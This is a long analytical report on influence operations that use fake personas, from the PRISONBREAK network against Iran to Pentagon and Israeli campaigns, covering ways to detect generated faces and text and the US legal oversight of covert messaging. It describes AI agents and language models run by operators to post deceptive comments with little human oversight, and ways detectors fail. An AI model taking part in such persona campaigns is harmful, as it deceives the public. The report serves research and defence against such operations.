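The profile pictures were also borrowed. Most of the 53 could be found on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and two came from stock photograph sites. Thirty showed a partly or completely hidden face. Dawn reported that many accounts had AI-generated profile photos, but the study reports none. Unlike a generated face, a hidden one gives analysts no eyes or teeth to check for signs of AI generation.

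It is less clear how much of the video was AI-generated. The researchers relied on visual errors and fallible detection programs. They wrote that they could not verify at least nine posts of explosions and unrest from 13 June, and that some of the videos might be AI-generated. A caption elsewhere in the study describes all nine as likely AI-generated, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

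### @TelAviv_Tehran

The account that posted the burning prison at 12:09 belongs in a separate category because it disclosed that its main character wasn't real. @TelAviv_Tehran joined X in May 2025 and features Sarina, a female reporter from Iran. One of its posts states that she is AI-generated, but viewers could not find out who had created her. Sarina mocks Iran's leaders, promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians, and calls for an uprising.

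The researchers concluded with medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK coordinated at least some of their activity. They listed five items that both had posted, including the Evin bombing video and the altered song. X's post numbers, which rise over time, show that @TelAviv_Tehran posted some of these items before the PRISONBREAK accounts listed alongside it, once by about six minutes, so it wasn't simply copying the network. It also differed from the network's accounts in other ways. For example, it apparently used a Gmail address instead of one at the network's unusual domain.

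The researchers also examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of @TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Because such accounts promote anyone who pays, the overlap may mean only that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK used the same supplier.

### Three possible sponsors

Fittarelli and colleagues compared three explanations using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the evidence, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and gives most weight to items that fit some explanations but not others.

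| Evidence | Israel's government or a contractor | US government | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Fits | Neutral | Does not fit |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli strikes | Fits | Neutral | Does not fit |
| Professional use of AI video tools | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Neutral |
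| Coordination with the pro-Israel account | Fits | Neutral | Does not fit |
| Activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Middle Eastern working hours | Fits | Neutral | Fits for some |
| Similar campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Sa'ar's repost of the Evin video | Fits | Neutral | Does not fit |

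The researchers rated Israeli involvement as highly likely, American involvement as medium-high and another government's as low. These ratings make more sense as judgements of how plausible each explanation is than as probabilities, because the top two couldn't both be above one half if one government ran the network alone.

Israel's score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks. Prior knowledge is inferred from the synchronised posts, so the table counts the same evidence twice. Sa'ar's repost adds little, because the video also fooled news organisations and he could have come across it as they did. Two items fit every explanation, so they don't help to choose between them.

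The American explanation has some support. Israel could have shared its plans with the United States, and Trump had posted in favour of regime change the day before the attack on Evin. Some of the personas that Meta linked in 2022 to people associated with the US military had also posed as Iranians. But the researchers noted that US officials apparently did not know in advance about Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025. They also described the pro-Israel account, the working hours and Sa'ar's repost as inconsistent with American responsibility, although their table marks all three as neutral.

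All three explanations in the table involve a government. The table omits the possibility that a private group of Israelis or Iranian exiles acted on its own, possibly with a friend in the Israeli military. Such a group would explain the Persian, the politics and the working hours, but it would be less likely to know about air strikes. An Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, is still the best explanation, mainly because the posts followed the war so closely. The researchers claimed no more than that, and wrote that they could not conclusively attribute the network without account data that X does not share with outsiders.

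### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

In the same week, the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker reported a separate Persian-language campaign run from Israel. It promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the shah overthrown in Iran's 1979 revolution. According to Dawn, people with direct knowledge of the project told the newspapers that it had recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram and write messages with AI tools. A private entity that received Israeli government support paid for it. As in the Stoic case, insiders described the money and the work, but the government's support for the entity does not prove that a minister ordered the campaign.

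The campaign may also have served Gila Gamliel, a politician in Israel's governing Likud party who hosted Pahlavi in Israel in early 2023, when she was intelligence minister. Some people involved in the project felt pressure to promote her. One AI-generated video showed Gamliel, Netanyahu and Pahlavi walking through a "Free Tehran", and much of its large audience was probably artificial.

L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* treats the Pahlavi campaign and PRISONBREAK as a single network. The published evidence linking them is thin. Some PRISONBREAK accounts used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared his speeches, but any monarchist might do the same. Suspicious monarchist accounts also existed before PRISONBREAK. Ahram Online's *Manufacturing opposition* cites a report on a set of these accounts, 46.3% of which dated from 2021 or 2022. The two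 campaigns may have shared staff or a sponsor, but nobody has shown that they did.

Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, thought backing Pahlavi was a mistake. He said restoring the monarchy was not a popular demand and that Israeli support for it reinforced Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States wanted to turn Iran back into a client state.

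### No known takedown

The Citizen Lab sent X its list of accounts on 30 September 2025. X had not replied when the study came out, and the network was still active, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*. X has published no known report of a takedown. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop, and no Israeli agency has publicly accepted responsibility for the accounts.

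In May 2026, however, a former Mossad official described similar work in an interview with the newspaper Israel Hayom (Ilnai, 2026, *Secret Mossad branch revealed*). The official, identified only as O., founded the intelligence agency's influence branch in 2021 and ran it until early 2026. He said that in the first hours of the 2025 war, his branch released blurred photographs of Mossad agents inside Iran to show Iranians that their government was not all-knowing. His account supports the Israeli explanation for PRISONBREAK because it describes an Israeli agency timing influence work to the same air campaign.

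The interview doesn't mention PRISONBREAK, but one detail in it suggests that the Mossad didn't run the accounts. According to Ilnai, regime change was not one of the agency's objectives in June 2025, yet the PRISONBREAK accounts were already calling for a revolution. That statement may be incomplete, since O. also described bringing down the regime as a gamble that his branch had begun to pursue in that war. Alternatively, another Israeli body or a contractor may have run the accounts.

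### Fake accounts in the 2026 war

Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the Mossad had built a set of fake social media accounts that spread material meant to destabilise the Iranian government. The agency also worked with real influencers, some of them inside Iran, and created others with AI. *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth* (Ilnai, 2026) calls the set of accounts a "poison machine" and reports that Israel had integrated this work with its air campaign.

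This describes state-run synthetic personas more directly than anything a platform has published about Israel. But it comes from people with reason to exaggerate the Mossad's abilities, and it names no accounts that an outsider could check, so it can't show whether PRISONBREAK was an early part of the same system.

The protests that began in Tehran's bazaar in December 2025 surprised the Mossad. A source told Ilnai that the agency had been trying to influence young people and Pahlavi's supporters and had no connection to the bazaar. In January, Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* described a hashtag campaign that presented Pahlavi as the only alternative to the government. Pahlavi joined in and Israeli accounts amplified him, but this does not establish who organised the campaign.

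The government in Tehran survived the bombing. In Ilnai's interview, published in late May, O. still predicted that the government would fall and argued that his branch's work would make that happen sooner. Nobody has published a measure of what the fake accounts contributed.

Ilnai also asked O. whether the branch's methods could be used on Israelis. O. replied that its accounts and channels had been designed for Iran and Lebanon, and that targeting another country would take at least a year of preparation. In October 2026 Palestine News Network reported that accounts previously linked to an influence campaign against Iran were promoting Netanyahu. Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian broadcaster, then cited a Haaretz report that fake Iranian accounts had urged Israelis to support him on election day. No public evidence links these accounts to the Mossad. A private operator could have redirected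 them without asking the agency, and the people behind the Pahlavi campaign had already been promoting a Likud minister.

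## How generative models changed scale and detection

In 2020, two of the French personas had AI-generated portraits. By 2026, software was running about a thousand accounts for an Israeli firm. The table compares nine cases from this period. It leaves out the Pentagon's news sites and the Hanover Institute because neither relied on fake accounts to reach people.

| Case | Removed or revealed | Generated material | Accounts | Reach | What exposed it | Strength of attribution |
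|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French network in Africa | 2020 | Two apparent GAN faces | 84 Facebook, 14 Instagram | About 4,700 Page followers | Facebook's investigation | Moderate: people associated with the military, no unit |
| Philippine army and police | 2020 | None reported | 64 Facebook, 33 Instagram | About 209,000 Page followers | Tips from Rappler and local groups | Strong: two institutions |
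| Indian army in Kashmir | 2022 | None reported | 1,198 Twitter, unknown number on Facebook | Mostly ignored | Facebook's investigators, then the press | Strong, but hard to check: one corps, from unpublished data |
| US Central Command personas | 2022 | GAN faces | 170 Twitter (some openly military), 39 Facebook, 26 Instagram | About 22,000 Page and 12,000 Instagram followers | Investigations by the platforms | Strong for one persona, moderate for the rest |
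| Pentagon campaign against China's vaccine | 2024 | None reported | At least 300 on X aimed at Filipinos | Tens of thousands of followers | Former officials who talked to reporters | Strong for the campaign, weaker for each account |
| Stoic | 2024 | Comments, articles, biographies | 510 Facebook, 32 Instagram, others on X | About 500 Page and 2,000 Instagram followers | Meta, OpenAI and outside researchers | Strong for both the firm and the ministry |
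| PRISONBREAK | 2025 | Video and pictures | 53 X | Up to about 60,000 views for some posts | Researchers who noticed a generated video | Moderate: inferred mainly from timing |
| Israeli for-hire network | 2026 | Automated comments | 215 Facebook, 1,044 Instagram | About 32,500 Page and 248,000 Instagram followers | Meta's investigation | Strong for Israeli origin, none for the clients |
| IntelEye | 2026 | Comments written and posted by AI agents | About 1,000 | Little, according to the firm | US intelligence agencies and security experts | Strong for the firm, no known state client |

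Generated material did not reliably bring larger audiences. The Philippine Pages had about 209,000 followers and no reported generated faces, while Stoic, which used a language model to write comments and biographies, had about 2,500. The comparison is rough because the Philippine operators had spent years posting to fellow Filipinos, and because some followers in each case may be fake.

Investigators also seldom found a network through its AI-generated material. PRISONBREAK is the clearest exception, and Stoic is a partial one because OpenAI could see what the firm asked its models to write.

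Generative models made it easy for operators to generate fake faces around 2019 and text a few years later. By 2026 operators could also produce multiple videos of the same invented person, and a few had handed entire accounts over to AI agents.

### Faces that lined up

Operators who use stolen portraits risk exposure because anyone can search the web for the picture and find its owner, whereas a generated face has no owner to find. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) reported that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed that year included accounts with faces probably generated by a GAN. They thought operators were trying to defeat image searches. Because this is a share of networks, the share of fake accounts with generated faces may have been much lower. In the US network, for example, Meta (2022) reported GAN faces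 on "some" of the accounts.

Most people cannot tell AI-generated faces from photographs. NPR's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* cited a study in which people had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Analysts who knew what to look for did much better, because the generated images had recurring flaws.

The most useful mistake for detecting generated faces was the position of the eyes. Many of the fake faces on Twitter came from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows a new portrait each time someone reloads it. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, explain that the model behind the site was trained on photographs whose eyes, noses and mouths had been lined up beforehand. The model therefore put the eyes in almost the same place in every portrait. Any one of these portraits looks ordinary,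 but the eyes line up when several are laid over each other. Graphika used this test on the French faces and, after some repair work, on one of the Central Command collages.

The generators also made mistakes around the face, probably because hats, jewellery and backgrounds vary far more than faces do. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024) studied 1,420 fake Twitter accounts with GAN portraits and found glasses that blended into the skin, earrings that merged with misshapen ears, impossible collars and surreal backgrounds. Two annotators agreed that 60.1% of the portraits had clear defects. The rest could pass as real on their own, though some accounts had a name that didn't seem to fit the face.

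A generated face could protect an account from an amateur's image search. But Ben Nimmo, who then led Meta's threat intelligence work, told NPR that to a trained investigator, the face was one more sign that the account needed a closer look. After looking at 200 or 300 of these pictures, he said, "your eyeballs start to spot them".

Images from newer generators lack many of these clues. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They are trained on pictures with all kinds of framing, so nothing in their training fixes the eyes in one place. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that diffusion images did not have the faults of GAN images, and that early studies had found the old detection techniques no longer worked on them. Operators can also avoid generated portraits, as PRISONBREAK's did by copying photographs,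 many with hidden faces.

### How common generated faces were on Twitter

Two research teams measured how many Twitter accounts had GAN-generated faces in 2023, before the company closed the free data access both teams used.

Yang and colleagues sampled 254,275 users who tweeted on 1 June 2023. A program picked out 1,181 profile pictures whose eyes were close to the usual position in GAN-generated faces, and two of the researchers then inspected them manually. Both judged 54 highly likely to be GAN faces and 113 at least likely, or 0.021% to 0.044% of the whole sample. At those rates, Twitter's roughly 40 million daily active users would include about 8,500 to 17,900 such accounts. The researchers called this a lower bound because their method misses heavily altered GAN portraits and faces from newer models.

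Ricker and colleagues collected far more pictures, 14,989,385, from accounts that tweeted between 7 and 15 March 2023. They discarded pictures without a large enough face and ran the rest through a neural network trained on portraits from This Person Does Not Exist and on real photographs. To reproduce Twitter's compression, they had first uploaded the training pictures to the site and downloaded them again. The network flagged 7,723 accounts, or 0.052%. In tests, it missed about 3% of the generated faces, and 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real.

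The two results are closer than they look. About a fifth of the accounts that Ricker and colleagues found belonged to a single cluster of 1,579 accounts, which posted strings of unconnected English words followed by a Chinese hashtag. All but three of these accounts date from the same five days in February 2023. Without the cluster, the estimate falls to 0.041%, which is inside the other team's range. Ricker and colleagues also left out accounts with no profile picture, which raises their percentage slightly.

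Neither figure measures influence operations. The largest groups of tweets promoted giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, but some accounts posted about the war in Ukraine, Covid vaccines or elections. The accounts had a median of 60 followers, compared with 165 for other accounts. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them, compared with 5% of a comparison group.

### Why most alarms would be false

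Rarity makes generated faces hard to police even with a good detector. Suppose that 0.05% of accounts have one, and that a detector catches 99% of generated faces and wrongly flags 1% of real pictures. Among a million accounts, 500 have generated faces and 999,500 do not. The detector correctly flags 495 accounts and wrongly flags 9,995, so the share of its alarms that are right is

495 / (495 + 9,995) ≈ 4.7%.

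A platform that suspended every flagged account would remove about 20 real users for each fake one. This is because the detector rarely misclassifies a picture but checks 2,000 real pictures for every generated one.

The eye-position test shows the same thing with real data. Of the 1,181 pictures it flagged, the researchers confirmed between 54 and 113, or about 5% to 10%. They had expected a low share and used the test only to make a shortlist.

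Ricker and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a very strict threshold. If 1.4% of the network's 7,723 alarms were false, it wrongly flagged about 108 of almost 15 million pictures, or roughly 1 in 140,000. That would be an excellent result, but the true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the team set and tested the threshold on 1,000 pictures labelled by hand and left out 90 that it could not identify as real or fake.

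A detector is much more useful on a group of accounts that investigators already suspect. If 100 of 300 suspicious accounts have generated faces, the detector from the example flags 99 of them and about 2 of the other 200, so about 98% of the accounts it flags do have generated faces. This is a good reason to look for coordinated behaviour first and check the faces afterwards.

Correctly identifying a profile picture as AI-generated doesn't prove deception, because a real person may prefer a generated portrait for privacy or fun. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) recommends building up evidence about content, accounts and coordination instead of relying on any single indicator.

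### Cheaper text

Language models solved two problems that earlier operators had. The fake newsrooms in Central Asia published articles translated too literally to sound like native Russian, a mistake that a current model would rarely make. Operators also used to paste the same sentence into many accounts, which made the accounts easy to connect, but a model can write a different version for each account.

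OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covered Stoic and several other operations, found that none had significantly increased its audience because of OpenAI's services. Nimmo, who had moved to OpenAI by then, said the operators were mixing human and machine writing. In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia China and Israel*, he described distribution as their main difficulty, because they still had to get the material to people in a way that seemed credible.

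Many operators have also used the models carelessly. Stoic's accounts used the same sentence in 118 posts. Yang and colleagues found 67 fake accounts because the accounts had posted phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT produces when it declines a request. The pro-Ukrainian network in Meta's August 2026 report used language models to write varied articles for its websites, yet one group of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. These mistakes helped investigators, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often more careful operators avoid them.

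Some operators have found that people write better material than models do. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian front organisation, the Social Research Center, that had recruited researchers in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what the centre published was their original research. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

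### The same invented person on video

A GAN website gave an operator only one picture of each face. That was enough for a profile, but a real person usually has photographs from different days and perhaps a video. By 2026 operators could generate these too and keep the face the same throughout.

Meta's main example of what it calls a "full-stack synthetic persona" comes from a Russian operation that invented the International Burke Institute, a think tank supposedly based in Israel. The institute's fake analysts and investigative journalists had AI-generated portraits on Instagram and talked to the camera in AI-generated videos. The operators also placed research papers under invented names on real academic websites.

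The operators spent about $6,400 on advertising, but only about 200 accounts followed the operation's Pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts. A Russian network aimed at Armenia's 2026 election also had videos that matched its personas' generated profile photos, and it attracted more followers, about 9,600 on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram.

The cases linked to democracies offer fewer examples of AI-generated personas. Al-Fassel's newscaster was probably AI-generated, and the reporter Sarina, whose creators are unknown, was openly presented as AI-generated. According to Meta, forensic analysis can still identify generated video in most of the cases it reviewed. But ordinary viewers don't do forensic analysis, and the PRISONBREAK video of Evin Prison fooled several news organisations.

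### Accounts that software runs

When a language model writes a comment, someone still has to choose the account, find a post to answer and publish the comment. An AI agent can take over these steps. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what a large group of such agents might do. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

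Much of their article is about what could happen, and they separate those projections from documented trends. No case in the table clearly meets their definition. The Israeli for-hire network had software that fetched comments from an AI platform and posted them, but Meta does not report that the network's accounts remembered past conversations or changed tactics on their own. IntelEye's agents come closer, though the firm has not published how they worked. In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen such systems "deployed extensively at scale" by hostile operators. The following month, the New York Times revealed IntelEye's thousand accounts, along with Iranian and Chinese agents.

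Agents need accounts, and working ones may now be scarcer than text, as IntelEye found. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use once they had aged, so the supply is evidently large. Meta reported them in its chapter on fraud, and they have no known link to any government. But the French and Spanish network that promoted Russian interests also appears to have obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms. A platform that detects these stockpiles early limits how many personas an agent can run, however well the agent writes.

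### A campaign among simulated people

Testing covert agents on real people raises ethical problems, so some researchers use simulations. For *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which a language model plays every participant.

Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians, who posted, followed one another and saw a feed. In the "active" version, 1,000 campaign operators joined them, guided by a hidden manager that tracked the campaign's progress and sent instructions. The matching baseline had the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. The researchers ran 13 such pairs for each of two campaigns. One was meant to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to lower trust in public institutions.

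Every civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each belief. When a civilian saw a relevant post, another call to a language model rated how persuasive it was and which way it pointed. A fixed formula then multiplied this persuasiveness by six other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and a discount for repetition, and added the result to the score. The campaign's effect was

(final − starting average with operators) − (final − starting average without operators).

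| Simulated belief | Aim | Effect on the 10-point scale | Share of processed exposures that changed a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Russia | Raise | +0.130 | 33.5% |
| Support for eating insects | Raise | +0.132 | 29.3% |
| Trust in public institutions | Lower | −0.336 | 90.4% |

All three effects were statistically significant, which shows that the operators moved the simulated scores. Researchers can use the records to trace a change back to the posts that caused it. The system also worked in a larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

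Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how real people would react. Their formula ensures that a post the model rates as relevant and persuasive will usually change a belief, but whether such posts do so in real campaigns is unknown. The results also depend heavily on the model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human readers. Nine in ten processed exposures changed trust in institutions, but only about three in ten changed support for eating insects.

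Distribution is also much easier in the simulation than in practice. One simulated account in eleven belonged to the campaign, and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator. On Twitter in 2023, roughly one active account in 2,000 had a GAN-generated face, and most of those were probably not political. The Central Command personas' tweets averaged less than half a like each. The simulation is better suited to comparing campaigns, or to testing detectors on data where researchers know which accounts are fake.

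### Whether behaviour still exposes networks

Meta found generative AI in every network in its August 2026 report, with uses ranging from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Such use had been much less common a year earlier. Meta concluded that behavioural detection still worked, because its investigators had identified these networks through behavioural signals, technical traces and connections between accounts. Nimmo and Agranovich had made the same argument about GAN-generated faces in 2022.

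There is good evidence that investigators can still detect a network with convincing faces and fluent text, because its operators have to log in, pay for advertisements and make accounts act together. For instance, better portraits would not have hidden the Central Command personas' regular posting times.

Meta's report can't show that behavioural detection catches most networks that use AI, because it leaves out the networks Meta failed to detect. Meta's investigators could truthfully write that behaviour had exposed every network in the report, whether they had found all such networks on its services or only one in ten.

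The Burke Institute network, Meta's own best example of full-stack personas in the report, also weakens the claim, because Meta found it after a lead from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Russia, that were promoting the institute. Meta's investigators may have confirmed the case from behaviour, but the lead came from a company that could see how the operators used its model. That lead would not have existed if the operators had run a downloaded model on their own computers, as IntelEye did.

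Cases found by outsiders are a better test, though most of them concern X. University researchers found PRISONBREAK, and X had taken no known action by the time they published. X removed the 300 accounts aimed at Filipinos when reporters asked about them, about three years after the campaign ended. These are clear failures to act, and probably to detect, but X and Meta have different staff and systems, so these cases do not show how often Meta fails.

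Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it could work here too. Suppose Meta finds 12 networks in a year and outside researchers, working separately, find 10, of which 4 are also on Meta's list. Meta has then found 40% of the outsiders' networks. If it found the same share of all networks, its 12 would be 40% of about 30. Counting the 4 networks on both lists only once gives

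12 + 10 − 4 = 18 known networks, leaving 30 − 18 = 12 unknown.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but Meta, OpenAI and researchers exchange tips, and conspicuous networks are easier for everyone to find. Both increase the overlap between the searches, which makes the estimated total too low.

Outsiders have also lost some of the data they would need. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) studied 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021, using a label that showed which app had posted each tweet. It found that accounts in a dozen supposedly unrelated campaigns, including ones from Mexico and Catalonia, had used 48 apps whose names began with "erased". The most likely explanation is a service that rented out posting software. Adding app data to an existing detection method improved it modestly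 but consistently.

This kind of evidence doesn't depend on what a post says, so better-written posts would not have hidden it. But X has since removed the label from the data it provides. Outside researchers now have to rely more on the content of posts, which AI can easily vary, because platforms keep much of the technical evidence to themselves.

### From output to changed opinions

People discussing the scale of AI influence operations often don't distinguish between how much the operators publish, how many people see it, how many respond, and whether anyone changes their mind.

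Before generative models, the amount an operation published was a rough sign of effort, because a person had to write each post. The Hanover Institute published more than 560,000 words in nine days, and that count doesn't measure how many people read them. Views are a closer measure, but operators can buy them, as someone probably did for the Pentagon's news sites.

AI has made likes, comments and shares less reliable evidence of real interest. The Israeli for-hire network, for example, could generate relevant comments under its own posts, and a researcher who counted them would have mistaken the operation's output for public interest.

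Meta's 2026 report describes an Iranian network of 35 accounts that posed as American activists, students and designers and ran meme accounts. Although about 79,400 Instagram accounts followed the meme accounts, a Meta spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also proposed joint posts to politicians and news outlets, without success.

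A fake persona that persuades one newspaper editor can reach all of the paper's readers, so fake social media accounts may not be the best way to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers the Social Research Center and an Iranian operation with invented journalists. NPR reported that, when OpenAI looked into the impact of these campaigns, those that placed false stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

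Evidence on whether fake personas change opinions is the scarcest. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. They also cite a study of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The results are compatible because people in a laboratory have agreed to take part and give the model their attention, while most Twitter users never saw the Russian posts or scrolled past them.

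The 2016 campaign relied on human writers, so it doesn't establish what cheaper and more responsive personas could do. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. No published study has measured what the audience believed before and after any of the nine cases in the table.

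## What law, doctrine and internal review have limited

In December 2019, a few months before the Pentagon began its campaign against China's vaccine, Congress passed a law that made secret military messaging easier to authorise and required regular briefings about it. Those briefings are secret, so the public doesn't know whether anyone told Congress about the campaign's fake Filipino personas. The White House ended the campaign after Facebook complained.

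Cases like this probably make the rules look weaker than they are. If an ambassador or a military lawyer blocks a persona campaign, there are no accounts for platforms to remove or reporters to expose.

### Covert action and the military exception

Under American law, the approval a secret influence campaign needs depends on who runs it. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. Soldiers posing as Filipinos to discredit a Chinese vaccine would seem to fit that definition.

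Before a covert action begins, the U.S. president must decide that it is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy objective and important to national security. This decision, called a finding, must be in writing, though in an emergency it can be written down up to 48 hours later. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and agencies may not spend money on the operation until the president has made one. The finding must name every agency that takes a significant part. Contractors must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

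The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, but after 180 days must either give the other committee members access or explain again why access is still restricted. The president can also delay the notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay.

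The committees cannot veto an operation, but they must be told about significant changes to it. When deciding which changes are significant, the president has to consider the risk of loss of life and the risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the operation becomes public. The vaccine campaign raised both risks, and American diplomats had warned the Pentagon about the diplomatic one.

The military can avoid these requirements because the definition of covert action excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities". It also excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. This second exclusion would probably cover the generated people that Joint Special Operations Command wanted for watching online forums, as long as they were used only for that.

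It was doubtful that influencing a population with which the United States was not at war counted as a traditional military activity. Congress removed that doubt in section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020. The section affirms that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment" to defend the United States, its allies or its interests, including where there is no fighting. If the president or the defence secretary authorises such an operation, it counts as a traditional military activity and needs no presidential finding. Most of the section now appears in the U.S. Code as a note to the section titled *Principal Information Operations Advisor*.

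Chesney (2019), a law professor at the University of Texas, noted in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* that Congress had used the word "clandestine" unusually in Section 1631, applying it to both clandestine and covert operations. Traditionally, a clandestine operation is one that nobody is supposed to notice, while a covert one may be visible but hides who is responsible. Fake accounts have to be seen to work, so they are covert in the traditional sense. Chesney also noted that Congress had not defined how serious a threat to American "interests" must be, which made the authority very broad.

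The section states that it neither limits nor expands the secretary's authority. Formally, Congress was only confirming an existing power, but it also settled a legal argument the Pentagon might have lost. DiResta and Perrino quote a defence official who told the Washington Post that commanders "got really excited" when the legal barriers were lifted in 2019.

### Which committee hears, and when

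For operations that take the military route, Section 1631 moved oversight from the intelligence committees to the armed services and appropriations committees. Those committees are notified later than the intelligence committees usually are under the covert action rules.

| Route | Who authorises it | Who hears in Congress | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
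| Clandestine military information operation, since December 2019 | The president or the defence secretary | The armed services and appropriations committees | At a quarterly briefing |
| Military information support operations (MISO) plan, since December 2022 | The head of a combatant command | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours after it starts, and in an annual report |

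Each quarterly briefing covers the previous quarter, so if the Pentagon had started a persona campaign on 1 April 2020, it could have waited until the end of September to tell the committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* adds that the Pentagon often describes its secret operations to Congress as part of a larger campaign. A member of Congress who heard about an effort to counter Chinese influence in Southeast Asia might not have learned that it involved telling Filipinos their vaccine was fake.

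The CIA ran a similar campaign under different rules. According to Reuters, President Donald Trump authorised the agency in 2019 to turn Chinese public opinion against China's government, and a small group of operatives used false identities on Chinese social media. Such an operation would ordinarily require a presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees. The Pentagon used personas for much the same purpose on a larger scale, but under section 1631 it needed neither a finding nor notice to those committees.

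Chesney thought Congress had probably made a mistake by requiring only quarterly briefings. Congress already required notice within 48 hours for sensitive military cyber operations, and in December 2022 it added a similar rule for psychological operations. Under section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after it begins carrying out a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the objectives, intended audience, techniques, staff, cost and expected duration. The committees also receive an annual report that lists every programme and the command responsible. If someone exposes a clandestine operation without permission, the Pentagon is supposed to inform the committees promptly.

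This would have closed a gap in the vaccine case. The military told Facebook that it was using many of its fake accounts for counterterrorism. If commanders switched such accounts to posting about vaccines today, that would almost certainly count as a change of scope, and the committees would be told within two days. But the first posts would already have gone out, and the law gives the committees no power to stop the rest. They could question officials, complain to the White House or cut the budget.

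Congress passed section 398 four months after researchers published their study of the Central Command personas. The timing suggests a connection, although the law doesn't mention the case. In the same act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to inventory its units that conducted influence operations online, which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

No public evidence shows that either reporting duty has prevented or stopped a persona campaign. Quarterly briefings were required throughout the vaccine campaign and the last two years of the Central Command network. The committees may have objected to other plans without the public knowing.

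### The ban on influencing Americans

The covert action statute prohibits operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Section 398 applies almost the same ban to the military by denying it money for clandestine military information support operations (MISO) designed to influence any of these.

Both bans depend on what the operators intend. The #Chinaangvirus posts were in Tagalog, which many people in the United States read, and anyone with an X account could see them. The posts broke neither ban as long as the military was aiming at the Philippines, even if Americans also read them. Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans. Congress gave the Pentagon's chief adviser on information operations the job of reducing the risk that Americans see material meant only for foreigners.

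This is the only American rule that seems to have been followed in the known cases. None of the persona networks tied to the US military was aimed at Americans, whereas the Philippine army's Pages targeted the Philippine public. The ban may explain the difference. But a military that wanted to persuade people in Kyrgyzstan had little reason to target Americans, so the cases don't show that the ban prevented anything.

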